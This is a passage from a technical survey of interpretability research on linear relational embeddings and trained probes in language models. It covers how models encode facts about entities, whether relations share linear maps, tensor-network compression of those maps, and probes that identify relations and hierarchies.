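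A probe can still use two shortcuts under this split. It can learn which answer is most common, so its score needs to be compared with the score of a rule that always gives that answer. It can also learn from names. Many people called Giuseppe are Italian, and a probe that picks up this pattern will often be right about new Giuseppes even if the model has stored nothing about them. A probe trained on the starting embeddings, before any layer has added facts, shows how accurate a probe can be from the name alone.

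### A probe trained on the model's own answers

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer and colleagues compared the LRE with a trained probe. The subjects are whole sentences, and the relations are questions about them: which language the sentence is in, which tense it uses, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B each sentence with the question and recorded the probability p(y) of every allowed answer y. Then they trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the model's state for the sentence without the question.

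The probe computes a score w_y · s + b_y for each allowed answer and converts the scores into probabilities q(y). Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(y) log (p(y) / q(y))

summed over the allowed answers and averaged over sentences. It is zero only if the probe and the model give every answer the same probability. This is stricter than faithfulness, which compares only the top answers. The targets are the model's answers, so the method does not require anyone to know the correct ones.

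The four data sets have between 8,090 and 10,000 sentences each. The researchers trained the probe on 80% of each set and scored it on the rest. The training sentences outnumber the dimensions of the hidden states, which are 4,096 for Llama and 2,304 for Gemma. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same probe after shuffling the hidden states, so that the probabilities no longer matched the sentences. The table gives F1 scores for how well the probes agree with the model's top answer at a middle layer. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

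| Question | Allowed answers | Llama, probe | Llama, shuffled | Gemma, probe | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Tense | 3 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Fact or opinion | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True or false | 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The LRE, computed from five examples, performed about as well as the probe only on true or false, where it was slightly worse in Llama and slightly better in Gemma. It failed on tense in both models, even though a linear map at the same layer reproduced nearly all of the model's answers. A relation may therefore still be linear when the LRE fails.

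It is less clear why the LRE failed. It needed a different prompt. With that prompt, Llama's answers on the fact-or-opinion question leaned heavily towards "False", and Gemma's answers on the language question leaned heavily towards "Arabic" and "Swahili". In four of the eight combinations of model and question, the best β was 5, the largest value the researchers tried, so a larger one might have done better. The probe also had thousands of training sentences, while the LRE had five.

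A good score can also be empty. If a model gives the same probabilities for every sentence, a probe with all its weights at zero can reproduce them. Valer and colleagues test for this with a collapse score:

collapse = 1 − H(average of p) + average of H(p)

H is entropy, scaled from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for equal probabilities. Suppose a model is certain that half the sentences are facts and that the other half are opinions. The averaged probabilities are then 50–50, which gives an entropy of 1. Each single answer has entropy 0, so the collapse score is 0. If the model is certain that every sentence is a fact, both entropies are 0 and the score is 1. Gemma scored 0.91 on fact or opinion, so a probe had almost nothing to predict.

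Llama's answers to the same question varied more, but they scored 0.63 against human labels, just below the 0.64 from always giving the most common label. The probe still reproduced those answers with a score of 0.88, so a linear map can capture how a model answers a question even when the answers are poor.

None of the four questions has more than 20 possible answers, and none is about a named person or company. The LRE did worst in GPT-J on relations with hundreds of possible answers, and these experiments don't explain why.

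### Probes for people, companies and films

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, tested relations closer to those of Hernandez and colleagues. They were checking a theory that models store a subject's facts as a sum of vectors, from which a linear map could extract each fact. They used the language model Claude to compile a list of 4,610 people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages, telling it to skip any entity if it was unsure of even one attribute. For each of 42 relations, they trained a map W s + b on 80% of the subjects in the category and tested it on the rest, in five language models with between half a billion and 14 billion parameters.

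The researchers trained the map's output to point in the same direction as the output word vector of the correct answer's first token. This vector is the row of the prediction head's matrix that produces the token's score. For each held-out subject, they then ranked every vocabulary entry by how well its vector matched the map's output. Even the largest category, with 1,662 buildings, left only about 1,330 subjects for training, far fewer than Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions, so again only the held-out scores are evidence.

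They mainly report the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct token. If the correct token ranks first, second and fourth for three subjects, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or 0.58, although the map's top answer was right for only one of them. The table averages their results over the five models.

| Category | Subjects | Reciprocal rank, starting embeddings | Reciprocal rank, best layer | Correct token ranked first, best layer |
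|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
| Companies | 1,312 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 1,662 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 328 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
| Films | 442 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

These scores are high for picking one token out of a whole vocabulary, but the starting embeddings already account for much of them. For people, a probe given only the embeddings of the name reaches 0.44. The layers raise this to 0.69, and that increase is better evidence than the full score that the model has added facts in linear form. For programming languages, the increase is only 0.10. The averages also mix relations of very different difficulty. In Qwen3-14B, gender and country of birth were among the easier relations for people, while religion and occupation were among the harder ones.

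To check that Claude's choices had not produced the result, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, a data set that aligns Wikipedia text with facts from the database Wikidata. This time they kept only facts for which the correct first token was among the model's top three predictions. In three models, the map ranked the correct token first for 53% to 55% of held-out subjects, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy again varied widely by relation. It was about 85% for the languages a person speaks and 30% to 35% for place of birth.

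Both tests compare the map's output with the true answer, whereas faithfulness compares it with the model's own answer. A low score can therefore mean that the model does not know the fact. Restricting T-REx to known facts reduces this problem, but a fact still counts as known if the model ranks the correct token third.

### Faults in the data

All these scores for facts about named entities count only the first token of an answer. Rohweder and colleagues examined how this affects the relations in Hernandez and colleagues' data. Of the 69 universities, 29 have names that begin with "University", and OLMo-3 gave "University" as its next token for 54 of 91 people. A map that returned "University" for everybody would have a faithfulness of 59%, the same as the fitted map.

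Rohweder and colleagues measured how common the problem is by the fraction of a relation's distinct objects that have the same first token as another object. It exceeds 25% for 6 of the 47 relations, and is 61% for mothers and 58% for fathers, who often have the same first names. Shared first tokens make a match easier, so they can raise a score but can't explain why the maps for mothers and fathers matched the model for only 7% of people in OLMo-3.

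Numbers caused a more extreme error. The relations between US presidents and their years of birth and election first scored 100% faithfulness. OLMo-3's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so the map only had to predict the space to match the model. After the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

The other fault is in the subjects. Rohweder and colleagues built an entity lens, which averages Jacobians over entities of one type in the prompt "… is known for" and lists the words the model is ready to produce about an entity. For Barry Sobel, an actor, the top five words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top result was the beginning of "whistleblower" or a related word, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its whistleblowing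 work. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the list included "machining" and "manufacturing", since CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. The last few tokens of a name seem to decide which entity the model represents.

Such a mix-up lowers any score based on the true answer, because the hidden state represents somebody else. Its effect on faithfulness is harder to predict. If the model also answers as though Barry Sobel were a rabbi, a map can match that answer perfectly. But the prompt for occupations lists other people with their jobs, and if it leads the model to answer "actor" while the subject's hidden state still represents a rabbi, the map's output will not match the model's answer. Hernandez and colleagues avoided many of these cases by keeping only facts that the model got right, although a lucky guess can pass that filter. Rohweder and colleagues give examples but do not estimate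 how many subjects are affected. They recommend that future tests score the whole answer and check which entity the model associates with each name.

### Do trained maps overturn the earlier failures?

The trained maps and the LRE produce answers in nearly the same way. An LRE ranks vocabulary entries by the dot product of each one's output word vector with the normalized result of W s + b. Ravfogel and colleagues rank them by cosine similarity instead. If their probe works on held-out subjects, it is a single linear map of the kind Hernandez and colleagues were looking for, so it would overturn a negative result for the same relation in the same model.

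Ravfogel and colleagues write that Hernandez and colleagues reported a lack of linear encoding for output word vectors. However, Hernandez and colleagues fitted their maps to the model's output state and used the word vectors only for comparison when they tested edits. The new result therefore adds to the earlier one without contradicting it.

It also leaves out the relations on which the LRE failed most clearly. The data collection instructions included each person's father, mother and spouse, but the seven relations for people in the final test do not. There is also no relation for CEOs. The closest is a company's main founder, and its score is part of the average for companies. Films scored lowest of all the categories, and several of their relations have people as objects, including director, screenwriter and producer.

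Training on more subjects may not help much when nearly every subject has a different object, as with companies and their CEOs. A probe like that of Valer and colleagues has separate weights for each answer, so it cannot learn weights for a CEO who never appears in training. A map to output word vectors can in principle produce a new name, but only if the company's state already contains information about the CEO that the same matrix can turn into the right word vector for every company.

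A successful probe would also not show how the model gets its answer. Edits computed from an LRE change the model's output, but a trained probe shows only that information is present in linear form, whether or not later layers use it. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. A model could hold a CEO's name in a form that one matrix can extract and still compute its own answer non-linearly. In that case the LRE would fail and the probe would succeed, and both results would be correct.

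Bad settings probably don't explain the poor result for CEOs, because the LRE did just as badly in OLMo-3 after a search over layers and values of β. A trained map might still do better. A fair test would train one on several hundred companies whose CEOs the model can name, and score it on others. The existing data has 298 companies with 287 different CEOs, and GPT-J could name the CEOs of fewer than a hundred.

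## Does each relation have a map of its own, or do relations share maps?

In GPT-J, a linear map fitted to occupations and the gender people associate with them also predicts the gender people associate with university degrees. It is right for about 65% of the degrees, roughly as often as a map fitted to the degrees themselves. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found several groups of relations whose maps are interchangeable in this way. They concluded that a linear map extracts a broad property of its subject, such as a gender or a country, and that all relations involving that property can use the same map.

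### Trying every map on every relation

Christ and colleagues looked for shared maps by cross-evaluation. They obtained a map fⱼ for each relation j and applied it to the subjects of every relation l, including its own. The results fill a square table:

F[j, l] = share of relation l's subjects for which fⱼ gives the right object

The diagonal holds each map's score on its own relation. If no two relations shared a map, all the other scores would be close to zero. If relations 3 and 8 shared one, both F[3, 8] and F[8, 3] would be high.

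The researchers call this score faithfulness, although they compare the map's output with the first token of the true object, not with the model's own answer.

Most maps for the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues did best on their own relation and failed on nearly all the others, although a few scores on other relations exceeded 0.7. Christ and colleagues then assembled a set of 79 relations, many of which they expected to share a property, and found clear groups of relations whose maps work for one another.

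| Relations | Objects | Do the maps transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Gender associated with a characteristic, a degree or an occupation | "man" or "woman" | Yes, about 0.65 in any pairing |
| Gender of a named author, scientist, athlete, actor or character | "man" or "woman" | Yes, but in a separate block from the row above |
| Country of a landmark or of a language | Countries | Yes |
| Antonym of an adjective or a noun | Many different words | Yes |
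| Maker of a computer chip, mathematician a theorem is named after | Names that the map can copy from the subject | Yes |
| Colour of a fruit's inside or outside | Colours | Yes, but each map scores only about 0.3 even on its own relation |
| An animal's young, the typical age for an occupation, a person's age at death | Animals, descriptions and numbers | No |

Some maps did at least as well on a related relation as that relation's own map. For example, the map for occupations did better than the map for characteristics at giving the gender associated with a characteristic. The blocks also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and in GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model related to GPT-J.

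### A property or a short list of answers?

A map can score 0.65 on gender without using the subject. If the object is "man" for 65% of the subjects in each relation, a map that always gives "man" scores 0.65 in every pairing. The data has only 19 occupations, so 65% is about three occupations more than an even split. Rohweder and colleagues make a similar point about LREs, which can match the model "by elimination" when there are few possible answers. A map that has narrowed the answer to two words will often pick the right one.

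The two gender blocks count against the simplest version of this explanation. All the gender relations have the same two answers, so a map that had only learned to give one of them should work equally well for occupations and actors. If such a map existed, the blocks would have merged. However, the split also casts some doubt on the claim that the maps extract gender. Christ and colleagues describe one block as concerning roles and the other names. The model may well represent stereotypes about nurses and the gender of a particular actor as different properties, even though people call both "gender".

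A short list of common answers explains the other blocks less well. The 836 landmarks in the original data lie in about 90 countries, so giving the same country every time would seldom be right. If a map fitted to landmarks also gives the right countries for languages, it must be using information about the language. Antonyms are stronger evidence still, because nearly every word has a different one and a short list of answers would not help.

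But a map for antonyms has to transform the word rather than extract a property such as a landmark's country. The relations in the block of chips and theorems have no meaning in common, yet a map can produce the right answers for both by copying part of the name. Christ and colleagues recognize this and call it the identity block. Copying probably also explains why, in the original data, the map for a word's first letter works for superlatives, since many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. The blocks therefore contain at least two kinds of shared map, one that extracts a property and one that performs an operation on a word.

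The failure of the age relations fits both explanations. The relations behind a lamb, a young intern and a death at 81 all concern age, but their maps have to produce quite different kinds of output.

Transfer can also occur because two relations happen to have the same objects. The original data lists both the capital and the largest city for 18 countries, and for nine of them the two are the same city. A perfect map for capitals would therefore also give the correct largest city for half of these countries, even if the model represented the two relations in completely different ways. A convincing test needs subjects for which the two relations have different answers.

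Part of the disagreement is about how to count relations. "The country of a landmark" and "the country of a language" are two relations in the data, but someone could call them one relation, "the country of", with two types of subject. If they are one relation, the country block shows that one map works across types of subject, which is a stronger form of Hernandez and colleagues' original finding. Christ and colleagues' claim is more surprising when people would usually call the relations different, as with a country's capital and its largest city.

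### Storing 47 maps in under a million numbers

If relations share structure, their maps should take less space to store together than separately. Each matrix for GPT-J has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, entries, so the 47 matrices have about 788 million in total. Stacking them gives an order-3 tensor, a block of numbers with three indices where a matrix has two.

Christ and colleagues replaced this block with a much smaller tensor network, a set of small tensors that produce a large one when multiplied together. For a relation R, with a vector v_R derived from its wording, the network builds the matrix

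W_R[s, o] = Σ v_R[r] · P₂[r, r′] · T[s′, r′, o′] · P₁[s, s′] · P₃[o, o′]

where the sum runs over r, r′, s′ and o′. P₁ shrinks the subject's 4,096 coordinates to a small number, perhaps 100. P₂ does the same for the relation's vector, and P₃ expands the result back to the size of an output state. The small tensor T in the middle combines the shortened subject and relation vectors. Appending a 1 to the subject's vector takes care of the constant b.

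The formula is easier to understand with the terms regrouped. Suppose the network shrinks the relation's vector to eight numbers, a₁ to a₈. Then

W_R = a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + … + a₈M₈

where M₁ to M₈ are the same for every relation. The network stores eight basic matrices and a recipe for mixing them. All eight also read from the same 100 directions of the subject's state and write to the same 100 directions of the output.

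The number of parameters is d(d_s′ + d_r′ + d_o′) + d_s′d_r′d_o′, where d is 4,096 and the other terms are the reduced sizes. With sizes of 100, 8 and 100, the total is 851,968 + 80,000, or about 932,000. Christ and colleagues trained such networks on the first token of the true object without changing GPT-J. Networks with fewer than a million parameters clearly outperformed the LREs computed from eight Jacobians, which used all 788 million parameters and had a mean score of 0.41.

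That comparison favours the network, because it is trained directly on the right answers, whereas an LRE is built to imitate the model. For a fairer baseline, the researchers trained a separate low-rank matrix for each relation with the same objective as the networks, and the networks again did better for their size. A rank-2 matrix for each of the 47 relations takes about 770,000 parameters in total. In a network of similar size, every relation can use the same 100 input directions, so sharing directions across relations evidently helps.

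Successful compression does not mean that the relations share maps. It worked on the original 47 relations even though most of their maps fail when applied to the other relations. Christ and colleagues conclude that the network exploits patterns beyond overlap in meaning. Two maps can combine the same basic matrices in different proportions and give entirely different answers.

In a separate experiment with arithmetic, a network learned all its training examples even when the researchers gave the relations random vectors. A high score on training facts can therefore come from memorization and is weak evidence of shared structure. When the researchers randomized the subject and object vectors instead, small networks could not learn even the training facts, so the networks rely on how the language model represents entities.

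In 34 of the 47 relations, the networks did at least as well on subjects held out of training as a rule that always gives the most common object. In the set of 79, they beat this rule in 49 relations, tied in 8 and did worse in 22. Their mean accuracy was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the rule. Many of the test sets are tiny. For example, holding out a quarter of 24 capitals gives a test set of six countries.

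This 12-point advantage is much smaller than the one Ravfogel and colleagues found when they trained a separate map for each relation. Their maps beat the most common answer by at least 35 points. However, the two results used different facts and mostly different models, and Ravfogel and colleagues kept only facts that their models knew reasonably well. The comparison therefore cannot show how much sharing maps reduces accuracy, but the compressed maps clearly miss much of what a linear map can extract.

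### Maps for relations that the network has never seen

A tensor network can produce a matrix for any relation that has a vector, including one left out of training. If the network has learned how the maps of different relations are connected, the matrix for the left-out relation should work. Christ and colleagues trained a network on about three quarters of the 79 relations and tested it on the remaining 20. It did better than always giving the most common answer on 15 of them, and better than the Jacobian-based LRE on 12.

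These totals make the method look better than it is. The network did well only on relations whose maps were practically interchangeable with the map of a training relation. It had learned to identify which block a new relation belonged to and reuse that block's map. Passing the relation's vector through a small non-linear network first did not substantially improve the results.

The result was very different for arithmetic, where the subject is a number and the relation is an operation such as "plus 6" or "minus 17". The researchers used 50 of these relations, each with 101 to 201 numbers. Averaged over three runs, the network scored 0.992 on the relations it was trained on and 0.96 on relations left out of training. Performance on held-out examples collapsed when random vectors were used for the relations.

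A short list of answers cannot explain this success. Every number in a relation has a different answer, so a constant guess would be right about 1% of the time. Reusing an existing map would not work either, because the map for "plus 6" takes 13 to 19, while the map for "minus 3" takes it to 10. The network therefore had to build a new matrix for each unseen operation.

Arithmetic relations have a regular order, with "plus 7" between "plus 6" and "plus 8". Most relations, such as "is the capital of" and "plays the trumpet", have no such order. If the vectors for the wording of the arithmetic relations are in the same order, the network can find the missing map by interpolation. In Paccanaro and Hinton's circle of digits, each addition was a rotation by a different angle, so every relation had its own matrix, determined by the angle alone. The arithmetic maps in GPT-J may form a similar family,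 in which no map can replace another.

### Can relations share a matrix but not a constant?

Cross-evaluation applies one relation's whole map to another relation. If two relations had the same W but different constants, each map would fail on the other relation, and the table would not show that they share W. Rohweder and colleagues therefore examined the anchor b and the subject term β W s of an LRE separately.

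The researchers tested the model OLMo-3-7B on two pairs of relations. The first pair was a country's capital and its largest city. To avoid coincidences, they used only the 22 countries, including Australia, Brazil and Turkey, where these are different cities and the model gets both right. The second pair was the sport an athlete plays and the position they play in it, for 24 athletes.

For each pair of relations, they kept one relation's anchor and replaced its matrix with the other's. Combining the capital relation's anchor with the largest-city matrix should give Sydney for Australia if the matrix determines the relation, and Canberra if the anchor does.

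The table shows how many subjects got the right object for the relation that supplied the anchor. The neutral matrix comes from the prompt "… is known for", which the researchers use for their entity lens. The currency matrix comes from a prompt for a country's currency.

| Anchor | Subjects | Own matrix | Partner's matrix | Neutral matrix | Currency matrix | Anchor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
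| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | – | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | – | 6 |

With the largest-city matrix, the capital relation's anchor still gave 12 capitals, 11 of them the same as before. The anchor alone gave none, so the capitals were not just default answers. For athletes, swapping the matrices gave one fewer correct sport and two more correct positions. The anchor seems to carry most of the information about the relation, and the matrix most of the information about the subject.

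The arithmetic of the prediction head shows how this could work. If u_t is the output word vector of vocabulary entry t, then, apart from a normalization that does not change the ranking,

score(t) = u_t · β W s + u_t · b

The first part depends on the subject, while the second gives each word a bonus that is the same for every subject. If capitals and largest cities share W, the first part must give high scores to both Canberra and Sydney when the subject is Australia, and to Brasília and São Paulo when it is Brazil. The capital's anchor must give a larger bonus to Canberra than to Sydney, and to Brasília than to São Paulo. One constant vector can do this if the output vectors of capitals have some direction in common.

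This would also reconcile the two explanations for the blocks, because a map can rely on a list of likely answers and still extract a property of the subject. The anchor works like the list, and the subject term uses information about the subject to pick an answer from it.

Athletes are a weaker test than countries because positions and sports are closely connected. A pitcher, for example, must play baseball. A subject term that supplied only the sport could give many correct positions if the anchor favoured a common position in each sport. The anchor alone, which uses no information about the athlete, was also correct for about a quarter of the athletes.

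The country relations do not fully share a matrix, either. The original map got the largest city right for 12 countries, but only 8 of those answers were still right after the swap. With the currency matrix, 6 of the 12 capitals and 5 of the 12 largest cities were still right. These results suggest that the matrices have a common part, which is larger when two relations have the same kind of answer.

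To check that the result did not depend on a lucky choice of examples, the researchers computed 500 anchors for each relation from subjects outside the test. On average, maps with the partner's matrix got 9.7 capitals right, compared with 10.7 for maps with their own matrix. The corresponding averages were 9.3 and 11.3 for largest cities, 17.3 and 18.3 for positions, and 20.4 and 22.0 for sports.

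The experiment has some limits. The researchers chose β = 3 after looking at an earlier version of the test that used the same athletes and some of the same countries. At this setting, the anchor is larger than the subject term, which may make it easier for the anchor to determine the relation. The anchor also contains an average of the relation's own Jacobians applied to the example subjects, so swapping the matrix does not completely remove the original one.

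The original maps were right for only 12 of the 22 countries. Several of their wrong answers were cities or names strongly associated with the country, such as Paris for Morocco and the Ivory Coast, Geneva for Switzerland, and "Kazakhstan" for Kazakhstan. In these cases the subject term produced something relevant, but the anchor did not turn it into the country's capital or largest city.

The father and mother relations would have been a harder test, because all the answers are people's names and the data lists both parents for 748 people. But the LREs for these relations almost never give the right name, so there was no working map to analyze. For the same reason, the currency relation could not be tested. The evidence for shared matrices therefore comes only from relations that a linear map already handles fairly well.

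Xia and Kalita found that, in GPT-J, W s alone does nearly as well as the full map on word-form relations, so the constant cannot select the relation. If the past tense and the "-ing" form had the same W and no constant, they would have the same output for every verb, so their matrices must differ.

### Can a probe tell which relation a model is using?

If the choice of relation is separate from the information about the subject, it may be detectable in the model. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to classify the relation, for example as "sport", "mother" or "constellation", from the model's internal state just before it writes the object. The probes do not produce the object itself, such as "trumpet" from Miles Davis's state.

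The researchers gave four models sentences from Wikipedia with the two entities blanked out and asked for the complete text. This way, the model has seen all the wording that indicates the relation before it has to write the object. They tested several kinds of input for the probes. The best was the separate contribution of each attention head, one of the parallel units in a transformer's attention layers. A head h at position t adds

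W_h Σⱼ A_h(t, j) V_h(j)

to the hidden state, where V_h(j) is the information the head takes from token j, A_h(t, j) is the weight it gives that token, and W_h is a fixed output matrix.

These probes reached 91% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, with five relations to choose from and five training examples of each. Accuracy fell to 65% when the researchers kept only what the heads took from the last token of the subject, so much of the information about the relation must come from elsewhere in the text. This agrees with the recombination experiment, in which a subject term from a different prompt often still gave the right answer.

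A harder version used 16 relations at once. The probes' average F1 score in Llama 3.1 8B was 72%, but scores varied widely between relations. The table gives some of the scores along with the number of distinct objects each relation has in Wikidata.

| Relation | Distinct objects | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 88 | 99% |
| Voice type | 96 | 91% |
| Original language of a film or show | 783 | 90% |
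| What a bridge or tunnel crosses | 15,572 | 90% |
| Sport | 2,170 | 76% |
| Follows (in a series) | 1,706,612 | 70% |
| Child | 1,216,423 | 48% |
| Mother | 371,609 | 47% |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 41% |
| Part of | 576,931 | 40% |

Popovič and Färber use the number of distinct objects a relation has, which they call its output range, as a rough measure of how specific it is, with fewer objects meaning a more specific relation. The probes identified specific relations more easily and with fewer attention heads. Among the exceptions, "follows" has the largest output range of all 16 relations but scores well above "mother", and "sport" scores below "crosses" despite having far fewer objects.

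Another measure may explain the family relations better. The researchers counted the Wikidata properties connecting each of 1,000 pairs of entities per relation. The average was 1.0 for constellations and 2.0 for mothers, since a mother and her child are linked by one property in each direction. The probes were less precise where more properties connected a pair. If the model represents several connections at once, in overlapping directions, a linear probe will have difficulty identifying which one the sentence is about.

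Popovič and Färber offer this as a hypothesis, because their evidence is correlations across only 16 relations. Generic relations may also be harder for the model to recognize from the text. Some of the easy relations have distinctive vocabulary, although they found that at most 8% of the probes' errors seemed to come from relying on typical words. Overlapping directions also wouldn't mean that "mother" and "child" share a map, since the probe identifies only the relation, without having to give the name.

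## Does a relation need different maps for different types of subject?

To link both Marie Curie and Kraków to Poland, a language model has to get from a person to a country in one case and from a city to a country in the other. Christ and colleagues found that one map can give the countries of both landmarks and languages, so a single map can sometimes work for more than one type of subject. But the number of maps can be ambiguous, because one matrix can contain two quite different matrices.

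### When one map and two maps describe the same model

Suppose that the hidden states of people all lie in one subspace, a flat region through the origin with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that the states of cities lie in another. Suppose also that the two subspaces are orthogonal, meaning that every vector in one is at right angles to every vector in the other. Let P₁ be the projection onto the subspace for people. It keeps the part of a vector that lies in that subspace and removes the rest. P₂ does the same for cities. People need the matrix A to get from their states to their countries, and cities need a different matrix, B. Now define

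W = A P₁ + B P₂

For a person, P₁ s = s and P₂ s = 0, so W s = A s. For a city, P₁ s = 0 and P₂ s = s, so W s = B s. A single map fitted to all the subjects will therefore work, while fitting a map to each type will give two different matrices, and both are correct descriptions of the same model.

A single linear map can even add different constants, a and b, for the two types if there is a direction t for which t · s is 1 for people and 0 for cities. The map can then include the term b + (a − b)(t · s), which equals a for people and b for cities.

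The two subspaces don't have to be orthogonal for a single map W to match A on one and B on the other. If a vector v lies in both, W v has to equal both A v and B v, so W exists exactly when A and B agree on every vector the subspaces share. Two 200-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space usually share only the origin. But if they are nearly parallel, W needs large entries to map them differently, and these amplify the noise in real hidden states.

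*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) points out that a probe reading a place's latitude from its hidden state could be the sum of one direction for cities and an orthogonal direction for natural landmarks. The researchers therefore tested whether their probes carried over between types of entity. They largely did, and the main exception was an entertainment data set. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a probe that separates entities a model knows from invented ones also transferred between types, including athletes, writers and cities. Latitude and familiarity are simpler than most relations, but these results show that models can represent some properties in much the same way for different types of subject.

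### What a gate does to the average

A model could instead switch between A and B with a non-linear gate:

F(s) = g(s) A s + (1 − g(s)) B s

where g is 1 for people and 0 for cities, and does not change for small changes in the state. The Jacobian is then A at every person and B at every city. An LRE computed from four people and four cities has the matrix (A + B)/2, and its output for a person is half the right answer plus half of whatever B returns for that person.

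Suppose, for example, that states have two coordinates. For people, (1, 0) means France and (0, 1) means Germany, while for cities the code is reversed. A leaves the coordinates unchanged and B swaps them. For a French person, A gives (1, 0), B gives (0, 1) and the average is (½, ½), a tie between the two countries. Every other subject also gives a tie, and multiplying by β does not break it. With six people and two cities among the examples, the average is ¾ A + ¼ B, which is right for every person and wrong for every city.

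If B s is zero for people and A s is zero for cities, the gate does no harm, because the averaged map returns half of the right answer for each type and setting β to 2 corrects the scale. Contamination occurs only when there is a gate and the two types share directions that mean different things for each.

Testing a map on a type of subject that was not used to fit it can help tell these cases apart, but the result depends on how the map was obtained. If the model computes A P₁ s + B P₂ s, its Jacobian is A P₁ + B P₂ everywhere, even at a person. An LRE computed only from people would therefore include the part for cities and work on them. If a regression is fitted only to people, the data contain no information about B, so with the usual penalty on large entries it would learn A P₁ and return nothing useful for a city. In the gated model, both methods learn only A. An LRE's failure to transfer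 is therefore better evidence of a gate than a regression's failure, which is also compatible with a single map.

### Hierarchies in five domains

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) compares maps for different types of subject in hierarchies such as Japan within Eastern Asia within Asia. The five domains are locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. In the domain of people, for example, Lionel Messi is a soccer player and a soccer player is an athlete. The paper computes a separate LRE for every level of every domain, each from eight examples. "Part of" therefore has one map from cities to countries and another from countries to regions.

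They then ran each map backwards to find a direction for every parent, such as "part of Japan", a technique introduced in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023):

v = average of W† (o − b), scaled to length 1

Here o is the model's hidden state for the parent. They classified a child such as Osaka by picking the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's state. They tried to change the model's answer by subtracting the old parent's direction from the child's state at every layer and adding the new parent's. They counted an edit as successful if the new parent became more probable than the old one.

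The training and test examples came from different branches of each tree. For locations, the researchers fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They kept only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test. The table gives accuracy followed by causality, averaged over levels, on the examples that all four models got right.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organizations | Organisms |
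|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

Some of the accuracy scores are easier to reach than they look, because the top level of the location tree has only five continents. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps still did better than a linear classifier, scoring 0.89 against 0.63 for people and 0.72 against 0.55 for organisms, even though the classifier's training data included some of the test examples.

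Sakata and colleagues suggest that the low causality in Qwen3 14B means the information behind its predictions may not be linear. Based on results in their appendix, the prompt format is another possible explanation. The main experiments used a long multiple-choice prompt. With a plain list of examples in the form "X is a Y", causality in the same model rose from 0.28 to 0.78 for people and from 0.12 to 0.47 for organisms, measured on all the facts the model knew.

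When the researchers applied a map from one domain to another in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains. Causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs the edits almost never worked. They also compared the directions that each matrix reads from the subject's state, using

overlap = ‖V_Aᵀ V_B‖² / r

where the columns of V_A and V_B are the r strongest input directions of the two matrices, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. Two random subspaces of 160 dimensions in a space of 4,096 would have an overlap of about 0.04. Overlap was consistently lower between domains than within them, and Sakata and colleagues concluded that the directions which affect the model's predictions lie in domain-specific subspaces.

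The derivation above shows that one matrix can replace several exactly when their subspaces are separate. The maps performed best with 150 to 250 dimensions kept. Five such subspaces need at most 1,250 dimensions, and the smallest of the four models has 3,072, so there is room for all five without overlap. Sakata and colleagues did not fit a single map to all five domains, so their results are compatible with one matrix made of five parts.

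The transfer results do not fit that picture neatly. If the domains were fully separate and each matrix read only its own subspace, a map from locations would be inaccurate on organisms. The accuracy measure may explain this mismatch. The direction for "mammal" comes from the model's own state for "mammal", so a matrix from the wrong domain can still classify a dolphin correctly if it preserves some of the similarity between the states for "dolphin" and "mammal". Editing is more demanding because it has to change the particular directions that later layers use.

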